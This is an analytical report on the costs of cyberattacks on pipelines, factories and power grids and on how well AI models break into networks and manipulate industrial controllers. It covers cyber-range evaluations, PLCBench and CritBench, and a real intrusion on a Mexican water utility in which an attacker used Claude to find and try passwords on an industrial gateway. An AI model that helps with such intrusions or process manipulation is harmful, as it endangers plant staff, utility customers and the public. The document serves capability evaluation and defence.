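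Research on the victims' customers gives the $10 billion figure better support. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) compared these customers with similar firms and estimated that they lost at least $7.3 billion in profits, about four times the losses that the directly affected companies reported. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), by the same economists, put the fall in the customers' profitability at 1.3 percentage points. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Adding the direct losses to the $7.3 billion gives a total of about $9 billion, close to the White House figure. However, lost profits are not the same as a loss to the whole economy, since some of the missing sales probably went to competitors.

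### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems after an attack in late August 2025. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that its British factories made no cars for five weeks from 1 September. Suppliers did not know how long the stoppage would last. On 23 September, the company extended the pause to 1 October and said it was still working out a timetable for a phased restart (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025).

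The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyberattacks by their effect on the economy, estimated in October 2025 that the attack had cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that it also harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. The centre placed the attack in the third of its five severity categories, so it evidently considers much worse attacks possible.

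The centre calculates the cost of an attack from six measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists four of them: lost business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems, and supply chain losses. Most of the JLR total is lost manufacturing output, according to BusinessCloud.

The £1.9 billion figure is a modelled estimate. Wells (2025), in Reinsurance News, gives a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and notes that the loss could be higher if the attack had significantly affected operational technology. The centre also had to assume how quickly the company would recover, because nobody expected a full recovery before January 2026. Over five weeks, £1.9 billion averages about £54 million a day, but a factory can keep losing money after it reopens if it restarts slowly, and it can earn some back by catching up on orders.

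Nothing published about these three attacks suggests that the attackers understood pipelines, ports or car factories. But the attacks don't show that shutdowns are generally worse than destruction. They hit some of the world's largest companies, while the known destructive attacks, apart from Stuxnet, mostly hit smaller targets such as a food plant and a local waterworks. Wrecking a major refinery might cost more than any of these three shutdowns did.

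### What destruction adds

An owner can often end a shutdown as soon as the computers are safe to use. Colonial did so within a week, and a plant with good backups may need only hours. But if a machine is broken, the owner has to repair or replace it, however good the backups are. The Israeli food plant, for example, had to wait for compressor parts from abroad.

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to cities, can take much longer to replace. Manufacturers usually build them to order, and few factories can make the largest ones. In the mid-2020s, utilities often waited two years or more for delivery. A utility may be able to restore power sooner by installing a spare, moving a transformer from a less important site, or sending the power by another route. But if an attack destroyed too many transformers for these measures to cover, some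 customers might get only rationed power until new ones arrived.

Destruction is also more likely than a shutdown to kill people directly. A generator that catches fire can kill the staff beside it, and a burst vessel can poison people in the next street. An orderly pipeline shutdown does neither, although people may still suffer from the lack of fuel.

Repairing damaged equipment may cost less than the income lost during the shutdown. In the power station accident that Freeman and colleagues scored, the lost income was two and a half times the cost of repairs.

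### A modelled blackout

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, models a far larger case, in which malware wrecks 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, about 7 per cent of the region's large generators. The resulting blackout cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Power returns to about half the affected area within three days, but parts of New York City remain without it for up to two weeks.

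The model has three versions. In the table, the time without power is an average across the whole affected region, and the last row is the economic loss divided by that average.

| | Standard | Longer outage | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90 per cent of the region has power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average time without power | 3.78 days | 8.08 days | 13.83 days |
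| Average time to repair a generator | 3.5 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Loss to the US economy over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Loss per average day without power | $64 billion | $67 billion | $74 billion |

The first two versions wreck the same number of generators, but the economic loss more than doubles when the power stays off longer. Insurers would pay $21.4 billion in the standard version, of which $633 million, or 3 per cent, would be for damage to the generators. If that damage cost five times as much and nothing else changed, its share would still be about 13 per cent. A legal limit that counted only damaged property would therefore miss nearly all of the loss.

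Power also returns long before the repairs are finished, because the region has hundreds of other generators. Some of these are undamaged but stay off at first because their owners don't want to reconnect them until they know what destroyed the others. Part of the modelled blackout is therefore a precaution, like Colonial's shutdown, although the owners would probably be less cautious if 50 generators had not just burned out.

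The scenario depends on generous assumptions about the attackers. They get into more than 100 sites, stay hidden for months, and consult power engineers about how many generators they need to destroy. Even so, protective relays save the generators at 57 per cent of the infected control rooms. The economic assumptions are round numbers. While the power is off, the affected areas export nothing, and their consumption and labour productivity fall by half. In reality, people would make some of the missing purchases later.

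Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable, but still likely enough to fall within the 1-in-200 standard for events that insurers must be able to withstand. Johansmeyer puts little trust in such extreme predictions because they extrapolate so far from so little data. The scenario's standard loss of $243 billion is more than three times that of the costliest event on his list, the SoBig virus of 2003, which he puts at $73 billion in 2025 prices. But his list can't show what a wrecked power grid would cost, because its 24 events are mostly computer viruses and none involved one. The scenario is more useful for showing which losses would be large than for predicting the total.

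### Customers and hours

A simple way to compare power cuts is to multiply the number of customers by the hours each one goes without electricity. For the 2015 attack in Ukraine, taking six hours for everyone, the result is

225,000 × 6 = 1.35 million customer-hours

If the attackers had instead destroyed equipment that took 30 days to replace, and nobody could restore the supply in the meantime, the same customers would have lost

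225,000 × 30 × 24 = 162 million customer-hours

This is 120 times as much. But a six-hour cut could do equal harm on this measure if it affected 120 times as many customers:

27,000,000 × 6 = 162 million customer-hours

An attacker can therefore make up for a short outage by causing a wider one, without breaking anything, but this may also be difficult. Repeating the Ukrainian attack by hand at 120 times the scale would take an enormous effort, since the attackers had to learn each company's control program. An attacker could instead trigger a failure that spreads through the grid, but this requires knowledge of power engineering.

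An attack can affect many people more easily in other industries. NotPetya spread automatically between companies that had little in common except their software. Colonial was a single company, but tens of millions of people depended on it.

### Where the measure fails

Two power cuts with the same number of customer-hours can do very different harm if one lasts much longer. A hospital with a backup generator can usually manage for six hours, but over 30 days the generator may break down or run out of fuel. A heated house stays fairly warm for the first few hours of a winter power cut, but after several days the cold can kill an elderly person who lives there.

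Deaths may therefore rise faster than hours. Suppose that nobody dies in the first 24 hours of a power cut, and that after this one person dies for every million customer-hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the pattern matters. The six-hour cut to 27 million customers would kill nobody. In the 30-day cut, the customer-hours after the first day are

225,000 × (720 − 24) = 156.6 million

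and about 157 people would die, although both cuts total 162 million customer-hours.

But some dangers begin almost at once. Traffic lights go out immediately, and someone who uses an electric ventilator at home may have only a few hours of battery power. The wider cut would expose about 120 times as many people to these dangers, so it could kill more people than the long one if most deaths happened in the first few hours.

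Financial losses don't rise steadily with time either. Lloyd's cites an estimate that ordinary power interruptions cost the United States about $96 billion a year, with 67 per cent of this coming from interruptions of five minutes or less. Even a brief interruption can stop a production line or ruin a batch. A short, widespread power cut may therefore cost more than a long, local one with the same customer-hours. In very long outages, the cost per day can rise again. Lloyd's expects businesses to move elsewhere and investors to lose confidence, which is why the last row of the table increases.

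The measure also leaves out how much help is available. If 225,000 customers lose power for a month, neighbouring regions can send repair crews and generators, and many people can stay with relatives. Far fewer people nearby could help if 27 million customers lost power for that long. That outage would total 19.4 billion customer-hours, 120 times as many as either of the other two, and the harm could be more than 120 times as great. An attacker would probably have to destroy a lot of hard-to-replace equipment to cause it.

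## How well do AI models break into industrial networks?

An intruder in the office network was enough to stop Colonial Pipeline, so an AI model that can break into networks could help cause serious disruption even without expertise in pumps or pipes. The best models can now take over simulated company networks without human help, but there is much less evidence on how well they can break into industrial networks.

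### A company network with no planted way in

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, and experts reviewed the network's security before the test.

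The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, although more time or different instructions might have helped it.

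Given only a high-level goal, a model had to find and exploit a route through the network to succeed. The institute found it striking that the two Astra models formed and tested their own ideas about the network's weaknesses and built tools to exploit what they found, behavior it had not seen on its ranges before. Despite its name, Zero Energy contains no power plant or other physical process, so the result concerns only access to the network.

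The attacks were also cheap. The median cost per success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Attackers who rely on luck need to reach many sites, and 200 successes like these would cost about $33,600 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. But real networks would vary a lot, and an attacker might have to pay for a way in first.

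Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no passwords, but they in effect began with a foothold in the network.

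Other conditions could have helped or hindered the models. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer weaknesses to find but also less to explore. The models had no internet access. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

The conditions are somewhat realistic for some industrial targets. A small waterworks may have no security team, and an attacker can get a foothold from someone else, as Voltzite does from Sylvanite. A refinery whose staff monitor its network around the clock would be much harder to attack.

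Avoiding detection seems to be one of the models' weaker skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 per cent of simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent of evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. This weakness matters more in attacks that require staying hidden for longer. The attackers who cut Ukraine's power in 2015 spent more than six months inside the power companies' networks, but someone who just wants to stop a plant may need to stay hidden for only a few hours.

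Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, since the institute considers that network hardened too. The two evaluators may define "hardened" differently, and the setup error may have let the models bypass some of Zero Energy's defences.

### A simulated industrial control system

The institute has a separate range for operational technology, called Cooling Tower, which R&D World describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck on the IT sections. Its failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

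In May, the AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. That range is a 32-step attack on a company network that ends in a full takeover and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Neither range had active defenders, and on both the models started with access to the network.

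Success on Cooling Tower meant completing the whole attack, but the institute's two posts do not describe the final step or mention a simulated cooling process that responds to commands. That step might stop a pump, or it might only get a controller to accept a command, which may change nothing physical. The three successes are good evidence that a model can complete an attack on a simulated control system, but not that it can predict or control what happens to a physical process.

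Three successes in ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even a 30 per cent rate might satisfy an attacker who can keep trying, since five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the owner. The ranges did not penalise actions that would set off security alerts, so avoiding them gave a model no advantage.

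These results are already old for a field moving this fast. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded even the faster trend. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so the trend measures skill at breaking in, not knowledge of industrial processes.

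The institute's December paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers only Zero Energy. Both Astra models would probably get through the IT sections that stopped Mythos Preview in April, but the paper gives no evidence of how they would handle the industrial part of Cooling Tower.

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the attacks and asked Dragos for help with the utility's case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

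The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. After breaking into the utility's office network in January, the attacker had Claude survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant's equipment and the office, along with software for monitoring and controlling the plant. The attacker had not set out to find industrial systems and showed little knowledge of them. Claude identified the gateway without being told what it was and singled it out as a valuable target.

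Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords and tried them on the gateway's login page, but none worked. Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had got into the industrial network, so there is no evidence that the intrusion affected any pumps or valves.

On the industrial side, Claude helped the attacker mainly by identifying targets. An intruder stealing government records might easily overlook a server with an unfamiliar name, and Dragos says that finding and ranking such targets by hand takes considerably longer than the few hours Claude needed. AI also cut tool development time from days or weeks to hours, although the techniques were already public. But the attack never reached a stage where knowing how a water network behaves would have mattered.

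If the gateway's software could send commands as well as display readings, the attacker might have needed only the correct password to stop equipment and disrupt the utility, without understanding how the equipment worked. The password may therefore have protected the utility more than the attacker's lack of knowledge about waterworks did.

The failed login is weak evidence about what current models can do. The attacker's models were older than the ones that completed Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, and a model that can discover new weaknesses might have found a way around the login page. The case is more useful as evidence about safeguards. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the institute tested, and most customers should find the public version much less helpful for an attack. But the Monterrey attacker also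 used commercial models, and whatever safeguards they had did not prevent the intrusion.

### The August 2026 warning

In August 2026, five American agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write tools for Siemens industrial controllers. The agencies say the attackers look for poorly protected controllers on the internet and connect to them with scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts can read and change a controller's data and program. The targets include factories, waterworks, and energy, chemical and food companies. Some of the targeted controllers are designed for safety systems.

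The agencies call this an active threat, but they mostly describe preparation. The agencies think the attackers are refining their tools on particular types of controller and studying the sites they can reach, so that they can cause disruption later. The advisory lists stopped production, damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible results of unauthorised access, but does not report that the campaign has caused any. According to *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* (Starks, 2026), Siemens said it had seen no increase in attacks and no new vulnerabilities in its products.

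Attackers hit American water systems around the same time, but those attacks are not evidence that the AI-written tools work. SecurityWeek reports attacks on operational technology in at least 12 states, with no confirmed interruption to the water supply. Officials linked those attacks to Iran, which the August warning does not mention.

However, the difference between testing and attacking can be small. The agencies say the attackers have written data to controllers as well as read it. If a controller is running a real plant, someone who changes a value just to test a tool may stop a pump by accident.

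According to Starks, former CISA official Michael Garcia wrote on LinkedIn that he had not previously seen a CISA advisory about attackers using AI scripts against operational technology. The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to develop such tools. It probably does for a beginner, but the scripts use existing open-source software to communicate with Siemens controllers, so an experienced programmer could have written something similar without AI.

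Brian Proctor, who heads a company that tests industrial security, went further in an email quoted by Starks, writing that an attacker "who has mapped your data blocks understands your process". Data blocks are the parts of a controller's memory that hold its values. An attacker who read them over several days would learn what normal operation looks like, which would help in hiding a change, as it did in the flood that Green and colleagues staged. But a list of normal values doesn't show what will happen when one becomes abnormal. An attacker could record 60 °C on the heated tank for a month and still not know when the relief valve opens.

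### What better access changes

An attacker's chance of causing an effect is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of causing the effect once inside. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker can reach the controllers at 10 per cent of plants, and an AI model that helps only with access raises this to 50 per cent. In both cases, an attacker who gets in can stop a plant 90 per cent of the time but break a chosen machine only 1 per cent of the time.

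| Aim | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the plant | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% |
| Break a chosen machine | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% |

Both chances rise fivefold, but an attempt to break the machine still has only a 0.5 per cent chance of success. Even perfect access would raise that to only 1 per cent. To do better, the attacker has to understand the machine, and testing whether a model can help with that requires a different kind of test, such as PLCBench.

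Gaining access is often most of the effort in disrupting a plant, so these results are reason to expect more attempts, including from people who could not have broken in by themselves. Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, but it is still relevant to industrial shutdowns because an attack on the office network alone can halt a company's operations. Skill at breaking in doesn't make a shutdown last longer, though, because staff can still restore backups or run the plant by hand.

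A model's ability to take over Zero Energy doesn't show that it could also work out how to wreck a turbine. Nor does OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, though the institute's result supports that rating as a judgement about breaking into well-defended networks.

Better access could still indirectly make destruction more likely. An intruder who can search an office network quickly is more likely to find the drawings and program files a planned attack requires. Easy access to many plants also gives attackers more chances to break something by accident or to experiment on live equipment, as they seem to have done at the Israeli food plant.

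## How are AI models tested on physical-process engineering, separately from intrusion?

To test whether an AI model can engineer a physical effect, researchers have to connect it to a controller and measure what happens to the process. The most informative test of this kind so far is *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI models a network connection to a real industrial controller and a physical goal, such as overfilling a tank, and recorded how far each attempt got.

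### Real controllers and simulated processes

The researchers used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers. Each ran a real control program, but a computer simulated the process it controlled. The simulation sent sensor readings to the controller, received its commands for the pumps, valves and heaters, and calculated what the process would do next. The controllers therefore worked much as they would in a plant, but there was no plant equipment to damage.

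The four simulated processes were a single tank, a heated process, a tank in which both the level and the temperature mattered, and a set of four linked tanks. For the single tank, the goal was to keep the level above 85 per cent for 30 seconds. The four-tank goal was harder because one tank had to stay above 85 per cent while another stayed between 45 and 60 per cent, and the pumps affected several tanks at once.

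Zhou and colleagues tested five models: OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and two from Chinese companies, Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model attempted every combination of four controllers and four processes three times, for a total of 240 runs across all models. Each run was limited to one hour and 100 actions.

The models were given the controller's network address, the general nature of the process and the goal. They could check a limited set of process readings and had public software for communicating with industrial equipment. They were not told which protocol the controller used, what its stored values meant or how its program worked, so they had to work out by experiment which value affected which piece of equipment. Green and colleagues did the same slow matching using stolen documents.

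The instructions told the models that the goal was achievable, which an attacker at a real plant can't be sure of. They also advised the models to change one thing at a time and then watch the process. Anyone could give a model similar advice, so this doesn't make the test much less realistic.

Before the test, the researchers ran every combination of controller and process untouched for an hour to check that it stayed stable. They also reached each goal with a script that used full knowledge of the system, so a model's failure can't be explained by the task being impossible.

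The scoring used records that the models could not see: a log of their actions, the captured network traffic, a list of the values that affect the process, and the simulation's history. Fixed rules, rather than a person or another AI model, turned these records into a score, so a model got no credit for merely claiming success.

### Where the runs stopped

The scoring divides each run into six stages. The last column of the table gives the share of runs that continued from the stage before.

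| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 of 240 | 79.6% |
| Read data from the controller | 142 | 74.3% |
| Changed any value | 141 | 99.3% |
| Changed a value that mattered to the process | 137 | 97.2% |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 83.9% |
| Held the target state for 30 seconds | 75 | 65.2% |

Zhou and colleagues call the fifth stage "disrupt", but it means only that the process left its usual range, which might or might not disrupt a real plant.

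Most of the early failures happened on two of the four controllers, whose protocols were hard for the models to use. On the other two, the models read data in 118 of 120 runs. A model that could read data could almost always change a value too, because the controllers in the test did little to separate reading from writing.

The overall success rate is the product of three fractions:

137/240 × 115/137 × 75/115 = 75/240 = 31.3%

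The first fraction, 57.1 per cent, measures how often the models changed a value that mattered. The other two measure what then happened to the process, and combined they come to 75/137, or 54.7 per cent. On these figures, changing the right value and producing the physical effect look about equally hard.

That impression is misleading, because the total combines one very capable model with four much weaker ones. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 runs and held the target state in 38 of those 40:

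40/48 × 38/40 = 83.3% × 95% = 79.2%

The other four models together managed

97/192 × 37/97 = 50.5% × 38.1% = 19.3%

The physical half of the task was the easier half for GPT 5.5. Eight of its ten failures came before it had changed a relevant value. The other models had serious difficulty with both halves, and more with the physical half.

The results for each process show the gap more clearly. This table counts only runs that had already changed a relevant value.

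| Process | GPT 5.5 | The other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Single tank | 9 of 11 | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Heated process | 10 of 10 | 10 of 26 (38%) |
| Level and temperature together | 11 of 11 | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Four linked tanks | 8 of 8 | 3 of 25 (12%) |

The weaker models did worse as the process became more complicated, as one would expect if the physics stopped them. GPT 5.5 failed in two of its forty runs, both times on the simplest process, so its failures probably had little to do with the difficulty of the physics. With so few runs, its true success rate at this stage could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 99 per cent, assuming the runs were independent.

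In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed most of the difficulty of reaching the controller by replacing the four commercial controllers with software that used one common protocol. They ran each model three times on each process. All 60 runs changed a relevant value, and 30 held the target state, including 10 of GPT 5.5's 12 runs.

The success rate after a relevant change was therefore 50 per cent, slightly lower than the 54.7 per cent on the real controllers. The reason is probably that easier access let more runs by weaker models reach the physical stage. If GPT 5.5 made a fifth of the runs and every model kept its earlier rate, the expected result would be

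0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 38.1% = 49.5%

A single average can mislead as a measure of how hard physical engineering is, because it also depends on which models get far enough to try it.

### What better process data changed

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether more information about the process would help the models. They gave the models extra readings, such as heater power and the state of the control loop, together with short summaries of recent changes. The models still had to discover which stored values controlled the equipment. The experiment used two controllers and three processes, and compared 90 runs that included the extra data to 90 matching runs that did not.

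With the extra data, the number of successes rose from 38 to 57. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2 per cent (38 of 86) to 64.0 per cent (57 of 89). All 180 runs found the controller and read from it, so the improvement did not come from those steps. The extra data therefore seems to have helped the models particularly with the physical part of the task.

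The whole improvement came from the four weaker models, which had trouble with the physics. They succeeded in 20 of 72 runs without the extra data and 39 of 72 with it. GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 18 runs both with and without the extra data, so the task on these processes was too easy to show whether better data would help the best model.

An intruder who can both read detailed process data and change values is more dangerous than one who can only change values. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that plant owners keep the data available to operators without automatically letting everyone who can see it send commands.

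### How far does this result reach?

GPT 5.5, the best model, had little difficulty with the physical engineering of simple processes. It had no drawings, labels or copy of the controller's program, but it disturbed the process in all 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need complete knowledge of a target in advance, because a capable model can learn some of it by interacting with the equipment.

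This also counts against the forecast in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that machine learning would make good attackers better without helping less sophisticated ones. The forecast concerned attackers who would train their own model of a plant on stolen data. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained such a model on records from a small water treatment system and found 27 ways to overflow a simulated tank. It was reasonable in 2020 to think that only experts could do such work. An attacker can now use a general-purpose model that needs no training on the plant, although someone still has to get the model access to the controller.

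But PLCBench is far from a test of engineered destruction. The researchers set the goals just short of the controllers' protective limits. In the single-tank plant, the target was 85 per cent full and the protection acted at 90 per cent, so a model could reach the goal without breaking the tank. It had to avoid tripping the protection, which takes some skill, but did not have to defeat it. The simulated plants had no independent safety system or relief valve, and the study did not measure equipment damage, effects across a whole plant or the response of human operators.

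The models could also make a bad change, see what happened and try something else, with no operator to notice. The simulated processes reacted quickly. At full power, the heated process warms by nearly 2 °C a second, so a model can tell almost at once whether it has found the heater. The factory's hot-water tank, by contrast, would warm by less than 9 °C in the full hour allowed for a run.

Specialists use "process knowledge" to mean a plant's documents, chances to test, and general engineering. PLCBench withholds the documents, allows almost unlimited testing, and requires only modest engineering. It is good evidence that testing can make up for missing documents on a small, fast process. The attackers at the Israeli food plant may have done something similar with its refrigeration. PLCBench is not evidence that a model could plan an attack that has to work the first time on a large plant,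 which is closer to what the makers of Stuxnet and Triton faced.

Zhou and colleagues compare the models' success to the step that made Stuxnet important, which was turning control of a machine into a planned physical result. The basic idea is similar, but Stuxnet faced a harder task because it also had to defeat a purpose-built protection system and stay hidden.

The result may also be out of date, because newer models have appeared. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a significant step up in cyber capabilities. But researchers would learn little about its engineering ability by repeating PLCBench with it, because GPT 5.5 already succeeded in 95 per cent of the runs that reached the physical stage. They will need harder processes to measure further progress.

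GPT-5.5 also shows why the two halves of an attack need separate tests. It did very well when given a direct connection to a controller. But according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it did not complete the attack when the AI Security Institute tested it on the Cooling Tower range. Someone who saw only the Cooling Tower result might have concluded that the model was poor at attacking industrial systems.

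### Electrical substations

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests models on digital substations, where networked devices monitor the grid and operate the circuit breakers. In 30 of its 81 tasks, a model reads a substation's configuration files, for example to count its protective functions. In another 30, it analyses recorded network traffic. The remaining 21 involve a live, simulated device whose values the model may have to change.

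GPT-5.1 did best, with an average score of 86.4 per cent across the published runs. The openly available Qwen3.5 scored 76.6 per cent, and GPT-5 mini and MiniMax M2.5 performed about as well. The smallest model, GPT-5 nano, scored 43.3 per cent.

The models did much better with tools that turned complicated protocol messages into simple functions. This result comes from a separate comparison of runs with and without the tools, so it does not match the averages above.

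| Model | Live tasks, without tools | Live tasks, with tools | All tasks, without tools | All tasks, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 56.5% |

The tools included no instruction in power engineering, yet they raised Qwen3.5's score on the live tasks from 25.5 to 82.4 per cent, so most of its earlier failures must have come from trouble with the protocols. Keppler and colleagues report, for example, that models often tried to change read-only values. The same kind of obstacle stopped many PLCBench runs before they reached the process.

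CritBench contains very little physical reasoning. Sixty of its 81 tasks (74 per cent) involve only files and recordings. The live tasks check whether a value in the device has changed, and they do not simulate current flowing through a line. In one type of task, a model has to change the limit at which a protective relay disconnects a faulty line, and it succeeds once the device stores the new limit. The model does not have to work out which fault would then go undetected, how much current would flow or whether the line would be damaged before a backup relay acted.

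The 2015 blackout in Ukraine showed that an attacker who only wants to open breakers hardly needs to answer such questions, so CritBench is quite relevant to disruption. For engineered destruction, a high score shows only that a model can read the documents and operate the equipment.

### Other tests that combine too much

A test can involve a realistic plant and still reveal little about process engineering. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used Claude to rebuild a cyberattack on a model of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could practise against it. According to the laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the attack had more than 100 steps, and rebuilding it took three hours instead of the weeks it would normally have taken.

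The researchers began with a written description of the attack, so the model did not have to work out what would harm the plant. They also built some of the tools in advance. *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, from Anthropic, reports that when one of these tools failed, Claude found another known way around the same Windows security feature. That was resourceful, but it did not involve process engineering. The test dates from summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models.

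More recent tests by the consulting company Booz Allen covered a whole attack. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) reports that leading models broke into industrial control networks and manipulated physical equipment in just over 16 minutes. But a single time for the whole attack doesn't show how long the models spent manipulating the equipment, or whether a model with the same hacking skills but weaker engineering skills would have been slower.

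### Give the model access and vary what it knows

A better test of process engineering would give every model the same access to the plant, with a working connection to the controller, a simple tool for reading and changing values, and a correct label for each value. Difficulties with protocols could then no longer hide how well a model understands the physics. The researchers would vary only what the model knows about the process.

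Suppose the heated tank is at 60 °C and a model has to predict the temperature after an hour at full power. Given that the tank holds 10,000 litres and the heater supplies 100 kilowatts, it can calculate a rise of about 8.6 °C. This takes general engineering knowledge and those two facts from the plant's documents, and even an expert would have to guess without the volume.

The model could also find the answer by experiment. Running the heater for ten minutes warms the water by about 1.4 °C, and multiplying that by six gives roughly the right answer for an hour. Comparing the three versions of the task would show how much a model depends on documents and how well it can replace them with an experiment.

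A full study might use four levels of information:

| The model receives | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Labels and current readings only | General knowledge is enough for this process |
| Drawings, manuals and the controller's program as well | The model can use plant documents |
| The documents and one short experiment | It can correct its expectations from limited feedback |
| The documents and a simulator for unlimited practice | It can find a solution by repeated testing |

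The model should have to write down its prediction before each change, because a success rate alone doesn't measure whether it understands the process. PLCBench records when a model changes a value that matters, but Zhou and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that the model understood it. A model that succeeds on its tenth try after nine wrong predictions has worked by trial and error, while one that predicts correctly from the start is closer to being able to plan an attack on a plant where it gets only one attempt.

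The processes also need to be more like real plants. Some should react slowly, and some should have an independent safety system, mechanical protection that appears only in the drawings, and operators who respond to alarms. A test of engineered destruction would have to simulate the point at which a machine fails. Researchers could invent the plants, so that a model couldn't recall a published solution and the results would be less useful to an attacker.

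The number of attempts matters when the results are poor. A model that fails all 20 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 14 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5 per cent of the time. Even that rate is worrying for an attack that could kill people. Researchers should also count refusals separately. PLCBench treats explicit refusals as failures, which is sensible for measuring what a model does but can understate what it is able to do.

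### Give the model the plan and vary its access

The opposite test would supply the engineering by giving the model a correct plan of which values to change and when. Researchers would start the model with a direct connection to the controller in one version, in the office network in another, and outside the company in a third. If the model succeeded less often when it started farther from the controller, a lack of process knowledge could not be the reason.

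Simulated company networks such as Zero Energy already test much of this half. PLCBench's common-protocol experiment is a small industrial example, because it made the controllers easier to reach and left the processes unchanged. The share of runs that changed a relevant value rose from 57 to 100 per cent. CritBench's special tools did something similar for substations.

Researchers would still need to run some complete attacks, because the two abilities may affect each other. Suppose a model gets to the controller in 50 per cent of attempts, and produces the intended effect in 50 per cent of the tests where it starts there. If the halves were independent, it would complete

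0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

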